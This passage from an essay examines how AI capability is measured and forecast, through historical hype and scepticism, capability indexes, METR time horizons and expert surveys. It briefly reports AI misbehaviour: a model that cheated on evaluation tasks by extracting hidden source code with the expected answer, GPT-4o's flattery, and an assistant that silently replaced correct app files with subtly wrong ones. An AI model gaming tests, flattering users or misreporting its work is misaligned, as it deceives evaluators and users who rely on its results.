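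Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so the software estimates them together with the models' capabilities from all the scores. Models tested on more than one benchmark allow the software to compare the benchmarks. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, the second must be harder, and a later model tested only on the second can still be placed on the common scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

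The index is most useful for judging pace. The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, finds that estimated capability has risen in a straight line over time. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 had 125.7 points in March 2023, so progress to GPT-5 averaged about 10 points a year. That number means nothing by itself, but a steeper line would indicate faster progress. Epoch AI warns that other measures need not rise in a straight line with the index. When it launched the index, for example, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete.

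An index score also depends on which tests the index includes. Artificial Analysis combines a different set of benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Live Science reported that Astra scored 61 on it, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Astra 53 on a newer version, 6 points above Sol. Whether Astra appears to improve on Sol therefore depends on the version of the index.

The ECI is much less informative about generality. Because it is a single number, it hides differences in what models can do. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning has 136.2 points and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 has 136.4, but they scored 22% and 51% respectively on the mock AIME. The index also cannot register an ability that none of its tests requires. GPT-5, which defines one of the fixed points on the scale, received no credit for storing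 long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework. A successor that could remember a user for years would get a higher ECI only if this also helped it on the existing tests.

### When voters and benchmarks disagree

Epoch AI leaves ratings like Chatbot Arena's out of its index because they don't run from 0 to 1, so the index can be compared with them. When Arena corrected its ratings for style in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose and GPT-4o mini fell. Epoch AI scores these models at 130.0, 128.1 and 126.1 respectively, so at least for these three, removing some of the effect of style moved the voters' ranking closer to the benchmarks'.

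The version of Llama 4 Maverick that came second on Arena was different from the one people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd, and its ECI of 133.6 is lower than that of at least ten earlier models, so votes and benchmarks agreed fairly well on that version. These are only two cases, and they don't show how closely votes and benchmarks agree in general.

Evaluations of an ordinary release can also give conflicting results. Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 40% for Sol. Astra also did better on long office projects, as measured by a checklist and a rating of its analysis, but its presentation rating fell. On GDPval-AA, the company's test of professional work, Astra scored about 45 points below Sol. If those points work as they do on Arena, judges would prefer Astra's work in about 44% of direct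 comparisons.

Astra also took 24 turns per task in GDPval-AA, while Sol took 45. The company doesn't say that this caused the lower rating, but a model that can solve harder problems may still produce less polished work if it stops sooner. The rise matters more than the drop for forecasting AI's ability to solve technical problems, though someone choosing a model for client reports would want to know about the drop.

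### The case for private tests

Some experienced users test each new model on a few tasks of their own instead of relying on votes or public benchmarks. The best argument for this habit comes from OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3, where Sol's low score puzzled the company's researchers partly because the model had done well at other games. It had finished Pokémon FireRed, and Mollick had shown it winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. These trials were uncontrolled, but a model that could barely play simple puzzle games would have been very unlikely to manage either. The mismatch led OpenAI to examine the harness.

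An informal test can also reveal faults that no benchmark covers. OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong with GPT-4o before its flattery became public. An informal test can also be closer to the user's actual work. An accountant who gives every new model the most awkward tax return she handled last year learns something about its usefulness in her job that she couldn't learn from a public ranking. If she has never published the answers, the model is also less likely to have seen them.

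But private tests are usually far too small to measure progress. Suppose a user has ten tasks, of which the old model solved six and the new one solves eight. If the new model's true success rate were still 60%, it would solve eight or more about one time in six. The user also knows which model is supposed to be better, may judge its answers more kindly, and can quietly drop a task that no longer seems interesting. Harnesses can affect private results too, and the Pokémon runs used one. Outsiders can't check a secret test, but if the owner publishes it, developers can train on it.

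A user can fix much of this without building a public benchmark. She can write down what counts as a correct answer before she starts, run each task several times, and ask a colleague to remove the models' names. With 100 attempts instead of ten, a model with a true success rate of 60% would have almost no chance of scoring 80% or higher, if the attempts cover enough different tasks. This takes longer than a casual test, and most people who post first reactions to a new model on its release day have not done it.

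## When observers expected too much and when too little

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page the next day. Twelve years later, a committee advising the US government printed some of the same translations as evidence that the field had achieved little since.

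### Sixty Russian sentences

IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) describes an operator who knew no Russian punching more than sixty Russian sentences onto cards. The machine translated each one in six or seven seconds. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the program worked. Its dictionary held 250 stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents, and six rules chose between the equivalents and put the words in order. For example, the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" can both begin with the stem "ugl-". When the program reached that stem, it checked a code attached to the ending that followed, and chose "angle" for "-a" and "coal" for "-ya". The program could check only neighbouring items, and the sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate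 clauses.

Most of the sentences were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as obtaining one substance from another. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more sentences like these. About twenty others dealt with law, politics and similar subjects, and the linguists had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them. The journalists mostly quoted these twenty or so sentences.

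The system was small, and nobody hid this. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, told his audience that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also predicted that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three, and guessed that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing. The Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954) reported a bolder forecast from Peter Sheridan, the IBM mathematician who had programmed the demonstration. He thought a machine could translate whole Russian books within three to five years if scientists started at once.

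Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956. Its researchers examined the codes from the demonstration for a few months and then abandoned that approach.

In 1964, the government agencies paying for this research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to evaluate it. Its report, ALPAC (1966), printed samples from four newer systems that had translated an article on space biology. Two of them printed "world/peace" because the Russian word *mir* means both and the programs could not determine which was meant. A descendant of Georgetown's system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". The committee also printed about a dozen of the 1954 sentences, noted that they were more readable than the newer translations, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

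Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, rightly considers this comparison between the newer systems and the 1954 program unfair. The newer systems were translating text they had not been prepared for, while the 1954 program could handle only the sentences its builders had chosen. Machine translation had become less fluent as it became more capable, so anyone who judged it by its prose would have thought it had got worse over the decade.

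ALPAC had better evidence than the samples. For instance, the Air Force was paying more for human-corrected machine translations than another government service charged for better translations done by people. The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". This was a fair judgement of the systems of the time, but people took it to mean much more. Most American government funding ended for about twenty years, and the public came to believe that machine translation was hopeless. But ALPAC had considered a sudden success very unlikely, not impossible, and had quoted Victor Yngve, a leading researcher who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day.

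The committee's chairman, John Pierce, wrote that small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", and that researchers would meet the real problems only when they worked with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

### Simon, SHRDLU and the first-step fallacy

Skills other than language also misled people. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written a program that proved theorems in logic, and in 1957 they announced that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their lecture, which also predicted that these machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". Simon and Newell expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat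 the reigning champion in a match.

Simon later predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was badly wrong, whether the deadline was 1980 or 1985. *This week in The History of AI* attributes the prediction to *The New Science of Management Decision*, a book from 1960, while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* dates it to a 1965 book.

Simon knew exactly how his programs worked, so the ELIZA effect does not explain his optimism. A person who can prove theorems can nearly always do easier things, such as understanding a story, and it was natural to expect the same of a machine. Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that researchers of the period may also have been optimistic because some of them thought it would be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works.

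Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, completed at MIT around 1971, conversed more impressively than ELIZA and was much less misleading. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a table of coloured blocks and pyramids. When a user asked it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU would state which block it took "it" to mean before moving anything. It could also answer questions about why it had done something. SHRDLU turned each sentence into a small procedure that searched or changed a description of the table, so its replies were true as well as fluent.

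SHRDLU's methods did not work for the rest of the world, though many people had concluded that they would once someone added enough knowledge. On the program's table, every noun refers to an object in a short list, and there are no people with motives, a past or a sense of humour. Winograd became a critic of this kind of AI. In an interview two decades later, he said that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line and had never tried to make the program good enough for a stranger to use.

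The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, had already argued that going from being unable to do something to doing it badly is usually a much shorter step than going from doing it badly to doing it well. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and prominent critic of AI, called overlooking this difference the first-step fallacy. People who commit it assume that a first success lies on a continuous path to general intelligence, so that every improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus liked his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be on its way to the moon. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the same assumption first among four fallacies of AI research and gave the excitement over GPT-3 as one example.

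A good first demonstration is weak evidence that a method can eventually be extended to ordinary text, because builders choose what to show. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method that can be extended has a 90% chance of producing a good first demonstration and one that can't has an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio of a good demonstration would then be only about 1.1.

First steps can also lead somewhere. Dostert called his demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, and their longest flight that day lasted under a minute. The evidence against the translation program was that its own developers had to abandon the method as soon as they tried to extend it. GPT-2's developers could keep their method and enlarge it, and each larger model did more on tasks that nobody had designed it for. By the time Mitchell wrote, there had been several steps in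 the same direction. GPT-5 later scored about twice as high as GPT-4 in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, but neither could store long-term memories, so some of what general AI requires may still be missing.

Bar-Hillel also made the opposite mistake. In 1960 he wrote that no machine would properly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone to give a machine all the knowledge of this kind that translation requires. He was right about the machines of his time and of the next few decades, but language models now handle such sentences routinely.

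### What a list of failures can't predict

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, tested GPT-2 by having it complete short passages. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join them, and GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen. After GPT-3 came out, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new set of failures. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's completion the person drinks it and dies.

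Marcus's examples were fair, and they showed that good prose did not guarantee even elementary common sense, but they were a poor guide to how later models would perform. In 2022, Scott Alexander tried them on newer versions of GPT-3 and found that the models got most of them right. He predicted that such errors would keep disappearing as models grew larger.

A failure shows what a system can't do now, but not how close it is to succeeding. Many problems need a series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it solves a ten-step problem with probability p¹⁰.

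| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving a ten-step problem |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A critic who looked only at complete solutions would see one model almost always fail and a later one usually succeed, even though the reliability of each step had risen by only 15 percentage points. Someone who measured the individual steps would be less surprised.

Marcus replied to Alexander that the company might have trained its models on his published examples, and that new failures of the same kind were still easy to find. Both points have some merit, and there is a further problem even without such training. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 30% of questions of a certain kind, and their failures are unrelated. If a critic lists only the questions that the old model failed, the new model will pass about 70% of them, although it is no better. Passing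 an old list of failures is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it looks.

The reply that new failures are easy to find has a similar weakness. If a model fails 50% of the time, a critic needs about 20 questions to collect ten failures. If the rate falls to 5%, the critic needs about 200, but the published list still has ten items. Testing whether a type of error persists requires writing fresh questions for each model and reporting how many it got right as well as wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues' result on hallucination, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, supports the sceptics better than a collection of funny answers does.

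Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, accidentally ran a decent test of this sort. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, whose forecasts based on prediction loss appear earlier, that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Less than three months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan had published that exam and discussed its answers online, so he tried a new one that GPT-4 could not have seen, and it got another A. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades but were right about GPT-4.

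Caplan took one grade as evidence of how good AI would be six years later. If he had given the same exam to GPT-2, he would probably have seen gibberish and might have been more careful.

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind over about the same period. In *The Economist* in June 2022, he described questions he and a colleague had asked GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. He found a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath the surface. The questions revealed a real weakness, but other users had already found that GPT-3 would reject much nonsense if they wrote in the prompt that it could.

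A year later, Hofstadter told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought machines that rivalled human intelligence were very far off, and he now feared they would soon eclipse us. Yet in the same summer he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about a piece GPT-4 had written in his voice, which he thought was a travesty. The two views are consistent, because he was still unimpressed by the model's writing but had revised his view of where AI was heading. His case shows how quickly an expert's expectations can shift, but he had not measured AI's progress in 2022 or 2023.

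### GPT-5 and the stall that wasn't

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many observers decided within days that progress had slowed. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes François Fleuret, a researcher at Meta, who wrote, "We are seeing the plateau." The newsletter's author also called the model "surprisingly incremental" but later decided that he and others had been too hasty.

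Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives METR's estimates from that August of each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time.

| Model | Time horizon | Increase on the previous row | Months between releases | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | | | |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 33 times | 34 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 times | 29 | 6.1 months |

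The last column follows from the others. A 33-fold increase is about 5.1 doublings, and 34 months divided by 5.1 is 6.7 months per doubling. Obsolete says the smaller increase to GPT-5 suggests a relative slowdown, while noting that it took less time. When that time is taken into account, there was no slowdown. Epoch AI's slightly different figures, 36-fold and 25-fold, lead to the same conclusion, and it considers both increases consistent with the long-term trend. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". These estimates mostly concern software tasks and are imprecise, so the difference between 6.7 and 6.1 months means little, but they show no sign of a plateau.

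GPT-5 seemed a smaller advance than GPT-4 because observers compared it with models released a few weeks or months earlier, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older ones. If ability doubles every six months, someone who sees a new model every 30 months will see a 32-fold increase each time, while someone who sees one every two months will see a 26% increase, even though the rate of progress is the same.

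Some of the numbers in the press were also misleading. A *New Scientist* article claimed that GPT-5's gains were smaller than GPT-4's on many benchmarks. When Obsolete asked which ones, the journalist pointed to a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 had scored 86%, so no later model could have gained more than 14 points.

The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-5*, adds that OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that people often judged GPT-5 by its fast version when they should have tried the one that reasons at length. The name also raised expectations. He quotes Peter Gostev, who went back to one of the oldest available versions of GPT-4 for a comparison and struggled to find any interesting task it could do. People disappointed by GPT-5 were partly comparing it with their memory of how much GPT-4 had astonished them.

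Observers disappointed by GPT-5 were right about several things. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport explains that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved on their predecessors mainly because developers made the models and their training data much larger, and that companies later saw diminishing returns from this. They turned to post-training, which he thought produced narrower gains. A former OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-5 confirmed that it did not get the roughly hundredfold increase in pre-training computation that separated earlier generations. GPT-5 therefore did not directly test what such an increase would do. But OpenAI's decision not to attempt one is some evidence that the company expected more from other methods.

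The best-argued disappointment came from people who had stated their expectations in advance. An analyst at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought an eight-hour time horizon was plausible by then. GPT-5 fell about 1.8 doublings short. METR's measure had been doubling every 135 days that year, so he was roughly eight months too early. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and for 2033 from 50% to 45%. He noted that progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical average, but he was disappointed because he had expected an even larger jump.

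AI continued to improve after Newport asked whether it was about as good as it would get for a while. Within about a year, it had almost completely solved FrontierMath Tier 4, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen about sixfold. The second result is some evidence against the view that post-training helps only with coding and mathematics, since the index consists largely of design, video and similar work.

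In Washington, however, the verdict spread quickly. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China again. Obsolete attributes that decision to the false story about GPT-5. Zvi is more sceptical, because Sacks and his allies had wanted to sell more American chips long before August. The disappointing launch probably gave them a better argument for doing so.

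### Something big

Six months later, the mood had reversed. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, which got nearly 50 million views on X. He wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He said he could describe an app in a few sentences, leave the AI to build it, and usually find the result perfect. From this he argued that the same would soon happen in other people's jobs, and he compared the moment to the weeks before Covid-19 changed everyone's lives.

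In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus replied that Shumer had given no data showing that AI could write complex apps without errors. Shumer had cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they require success only half the time, or that the tasks are mostly about coding. He had also left out METR's trial in which programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Marcus quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose AI assistant had deleted correctly pronounced sound files from her app and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

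Marcus was right that "usually perfect" was an anecdote, and that a 50% success rate is far from enough for a model to replace anyone. The 50% standard matters less for judging the pace of progress, because METR applies it to both old and new models. His evidence from the slowdown trial was a year old. METR's second trial, published the same month, suggested a speed-up, but the result was not reliable.

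Marcus conceded that something had changed. A friend of his, a skilled programmer, had also noticed that people could now describe a program, let the AI work, and sometimes get the right answer. The friend thought this made the tools more dangerous, because people trust a system more as its output comes closer to looking right. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted Shumer's claim about what AI could do but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions irresponsible. They disputed his view that a small number of people are shaping the future, arguing that anyone can now use AI to build things. They gave examples of people AI had helped but no measurements, so their agreement adds little to his evidence.

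Later measurements supported Shumer's sense of a rapid change more than his description of the results. In METR's survey that spring, technical workers reported much larger gains in speed than in value. In July the best AI agent still failed most Remote Labor Index projects, though many of them require skills that an app developer doesn't need. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Shumer had noticed a real acceleration within a few months of its start. Readers of his essay could not have known this, because someone merely excited by two new models would have written much the same thing.

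Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused another wave of alarm that spring, and in May Marcus argued that it was close to the existing trend. Even if he was right, his argument answers only people who thought progress had suddenly sped up. When ability doubles every few months, a model that is on trend can still be the first able to do something dangerous. Whether Mythos was alarming depended on what it could do, which can't be determined from the trend alone.

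### No fire alarm

These swings of opinion are consistent with the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people would not all agree AGI was close until it arrived.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When a student was alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, only 38% of the groups did. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it. People look at one another to see whether there is a problem, and everyone tries to look calm. In Yudkowsky's view, smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but the alarm matters because once it rings, nobody feels foolish for leaving.

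Yudkowsky argued that people who are waiting for an unmistakable sign of AGI before they prepare have no reason to expect one in time, because even the people doing the work may not know how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told his brother that it was fifty years away. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was very probably impossible three years before he ran the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years, and getting a long silence in response.

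Yudkowsky's argument holds up well as a warning about evidence. If no clear sign would appear either five or fifty years before AGI, then the absence of a sign is about equally likely in both cases and should neither reassure nor alarm anyone. People sometimes use the essay as though the lack of a sign were a reason to think AGI is near, but Yudkowsky did not claim to know when it would come.

The argument is less convincing as a prediction about people. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people often deal with real fires without waiting for an alarm. Someone smells smoke and says so, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. Something like this happened in 2023, when worrying about AI became much less embarrassing. After GPT-4 came out, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, began to warn publicly that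 advanced AI could threaten humanity. Thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Yudkowsky can answer that the worry didn't last, and the reaction to GPT-5 supports him. The model's dull launch persuaded many people in Washington that AGI was no longer a concern, although the measurements had barely changed. AI has so far produced something closer to a series of alarms that some people heed and others dismiss.

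### Why these cases give no error rate

Yudkowsky could choose Wright and Fermi because they were famous and badly wrong. Simon was as much an insider as they were, but he was wrong in the other direction. One can find enough such stories, including most of the cases above, to support almost any view of how observers usually err.

As an invented example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 judgements about AI are roughly right and 100 are badly wrong, and that writers later retell one in five of the bad ones and one in a hundred of the others. They will retell 20 bad judgements and nine sensible ones, so 69% of the famous judgements will be wrong, compared with 10% of all the judgements. Other research groups dismissed the translation machine in 1954, but hardly anyone remembers the people who thought it was a nice trick that would take decades to become useful.

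The balance between optimists and sceptics in a list of mistaken predictions also depends on when someone makes the list. In 2010 it would have contained mostly people who had expected too much, such as Simon and Dostert. Since 2020 it has also included sceptics, such as Marcus on frogs and Caplan on his exam. Optimists tend to give dates, so their mistakes become clear when the dates pass. A sceptic who says only that a machine will never do something can't be proved wrong until a machine does it, so sceptics' mistakes become clear during periods of rapid progress.

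*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases, including the optimism of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's criticism of the field. Even careful case studies like these can show how a prediction went wrong or why it was insightful, but not how often predictions of its kind come true. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala) instead compiles a database of 95 predicted dates for the arrival of AI, and finds that the experts contradicted one another.

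## Methods for forecasting capability and their record

Armstrong and Sotala also found that more than a third of their 95 dates fell roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade, so the older predictions in this group have already failed. They reported that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts found in 2016 that this comparison resulted from a data-handling error.

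Many of those predictors gave a date but no method that others could repeat. Forecasters today can extrapolate a measured trend, survey experts, pool the views of a panel or write a detailed scenario. Some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks it also pays skilled professionals to try them, and it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, t. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each agent gets six runs at every task. METR then fits a curve to the results:

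P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is therefore 50%. Each doubling of a task's length lowers the log odds of success by β.

METR's first time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The log odds of an 80% chance are ln 4, or 1.39, and 289 minutes is 3.4 doublings of 27 minutes, so the curve's slope, β, is 1.39/3.4, or about 0.41. With a slope this shallow, Opus 4.5 has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task but a 99% chance only on tasks of about seven seconds or less. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

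A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone. The AI's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would often be much faster.

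Software checks most results, so impressions have little effect on the scoring, but the choice of tasks matters a great deal. In January, METR (2026) released a new version of the suite with 228 tasks instead of 170. Although neither model had changed, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5. The gap between the two models grew from about 26-fold to 61-fold, and the average doubling time fell from about 6.2 months to 4.9.

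### How far away is a month-long task?

Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite was 320 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 31 times as long, or five doublings. The forecast date for reaching a month-long horizon depends on which past period's trend the forecaster extrapolates.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Date, counting from Opus 4.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|
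| 2019 | 196 days | about 970 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |

These dates are for a 50% success rate. With the same β, 80% success on month-long tasks would take another 3.4 doublings, which adds 300 to 670 days. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings.

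Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a method that does not assume that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and early 2025 was within this easier range. The growth since then can't be explained this way, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and from there to Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

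Long tasks are the bigger problem. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five tasks, which included competing to train a small language model quickly and rating a set of philosophical arguments.

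On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

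These second-hand figures allow a rough test of the January trends. Extending the trends from Opus 4.5 to Astra's release in September 2026 gives a horizon of about 15 hours for the slowest, 24 hours for the middle one and 48 hours for the fastest. A working week is about 40 hours, so the fastest trend came closest, although the tasks have changed since January. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around April 2027.

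Forecasters who used the horizon mostly expected less. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is at about her 80th percentile, so her stated range has been more accurate than she concluded.

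Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, who lengthened his timelines after GPT-5, expected the time horizon to double every 170 days. At that rate, it would have reached about 11 hours in September 2026 starting from GPT-5's original measurement, or 18 hours from the revised one. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January release, estimated growth at about ten times a year and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computation companies use. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still growth of ten times a year.

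### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives a few dates or probabilities. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
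|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved in six years, then moved by 13 years in little more than one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys. Respondents may have been reacting to conversations with chatbots or to better test results, but we can't tell which from the survey because it recorded only their dates, not their reasons.

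The last column shows how much a question's wording affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* and others when they would be able to carry out every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, that they find hard to imagine a machine doing.

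A second, smaller wording effect arose because some respondents were asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, while others were asked for the chance by a fixed date, such as 20 years ahead. The first group's forecasts were earlier. AI Impacts sensibly averages over both forms, but the result still depends on the choice of those two forms.

Forecasts from two versions of a question differed by 69 years, several times the shift that followed ChatGPT. Anyone who cites expert opinion therefore has to quote the question as well as the date. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, so the most interested people may be overrepresented, but the wording effect would remain even if everyone had answered.

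Some of the survey's nearer forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the median respondent expected that by 2026 AI would be able to write a high-school essay that would earn good grades. ChatGPT could write passable ones by the end of 2022. The same respondents expected a machine to be able to write a bestselling novel by 2049.

### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of forecasting politics and economics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as an AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives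 this century, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Headlines can easily omit that condition. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives by 2100, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

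In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast and change it later, expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By the end of 2024, their median forecast was 2031. In July 2026 it was October 2032, about a year later, while scores on hard benchmarks had risen quickly.

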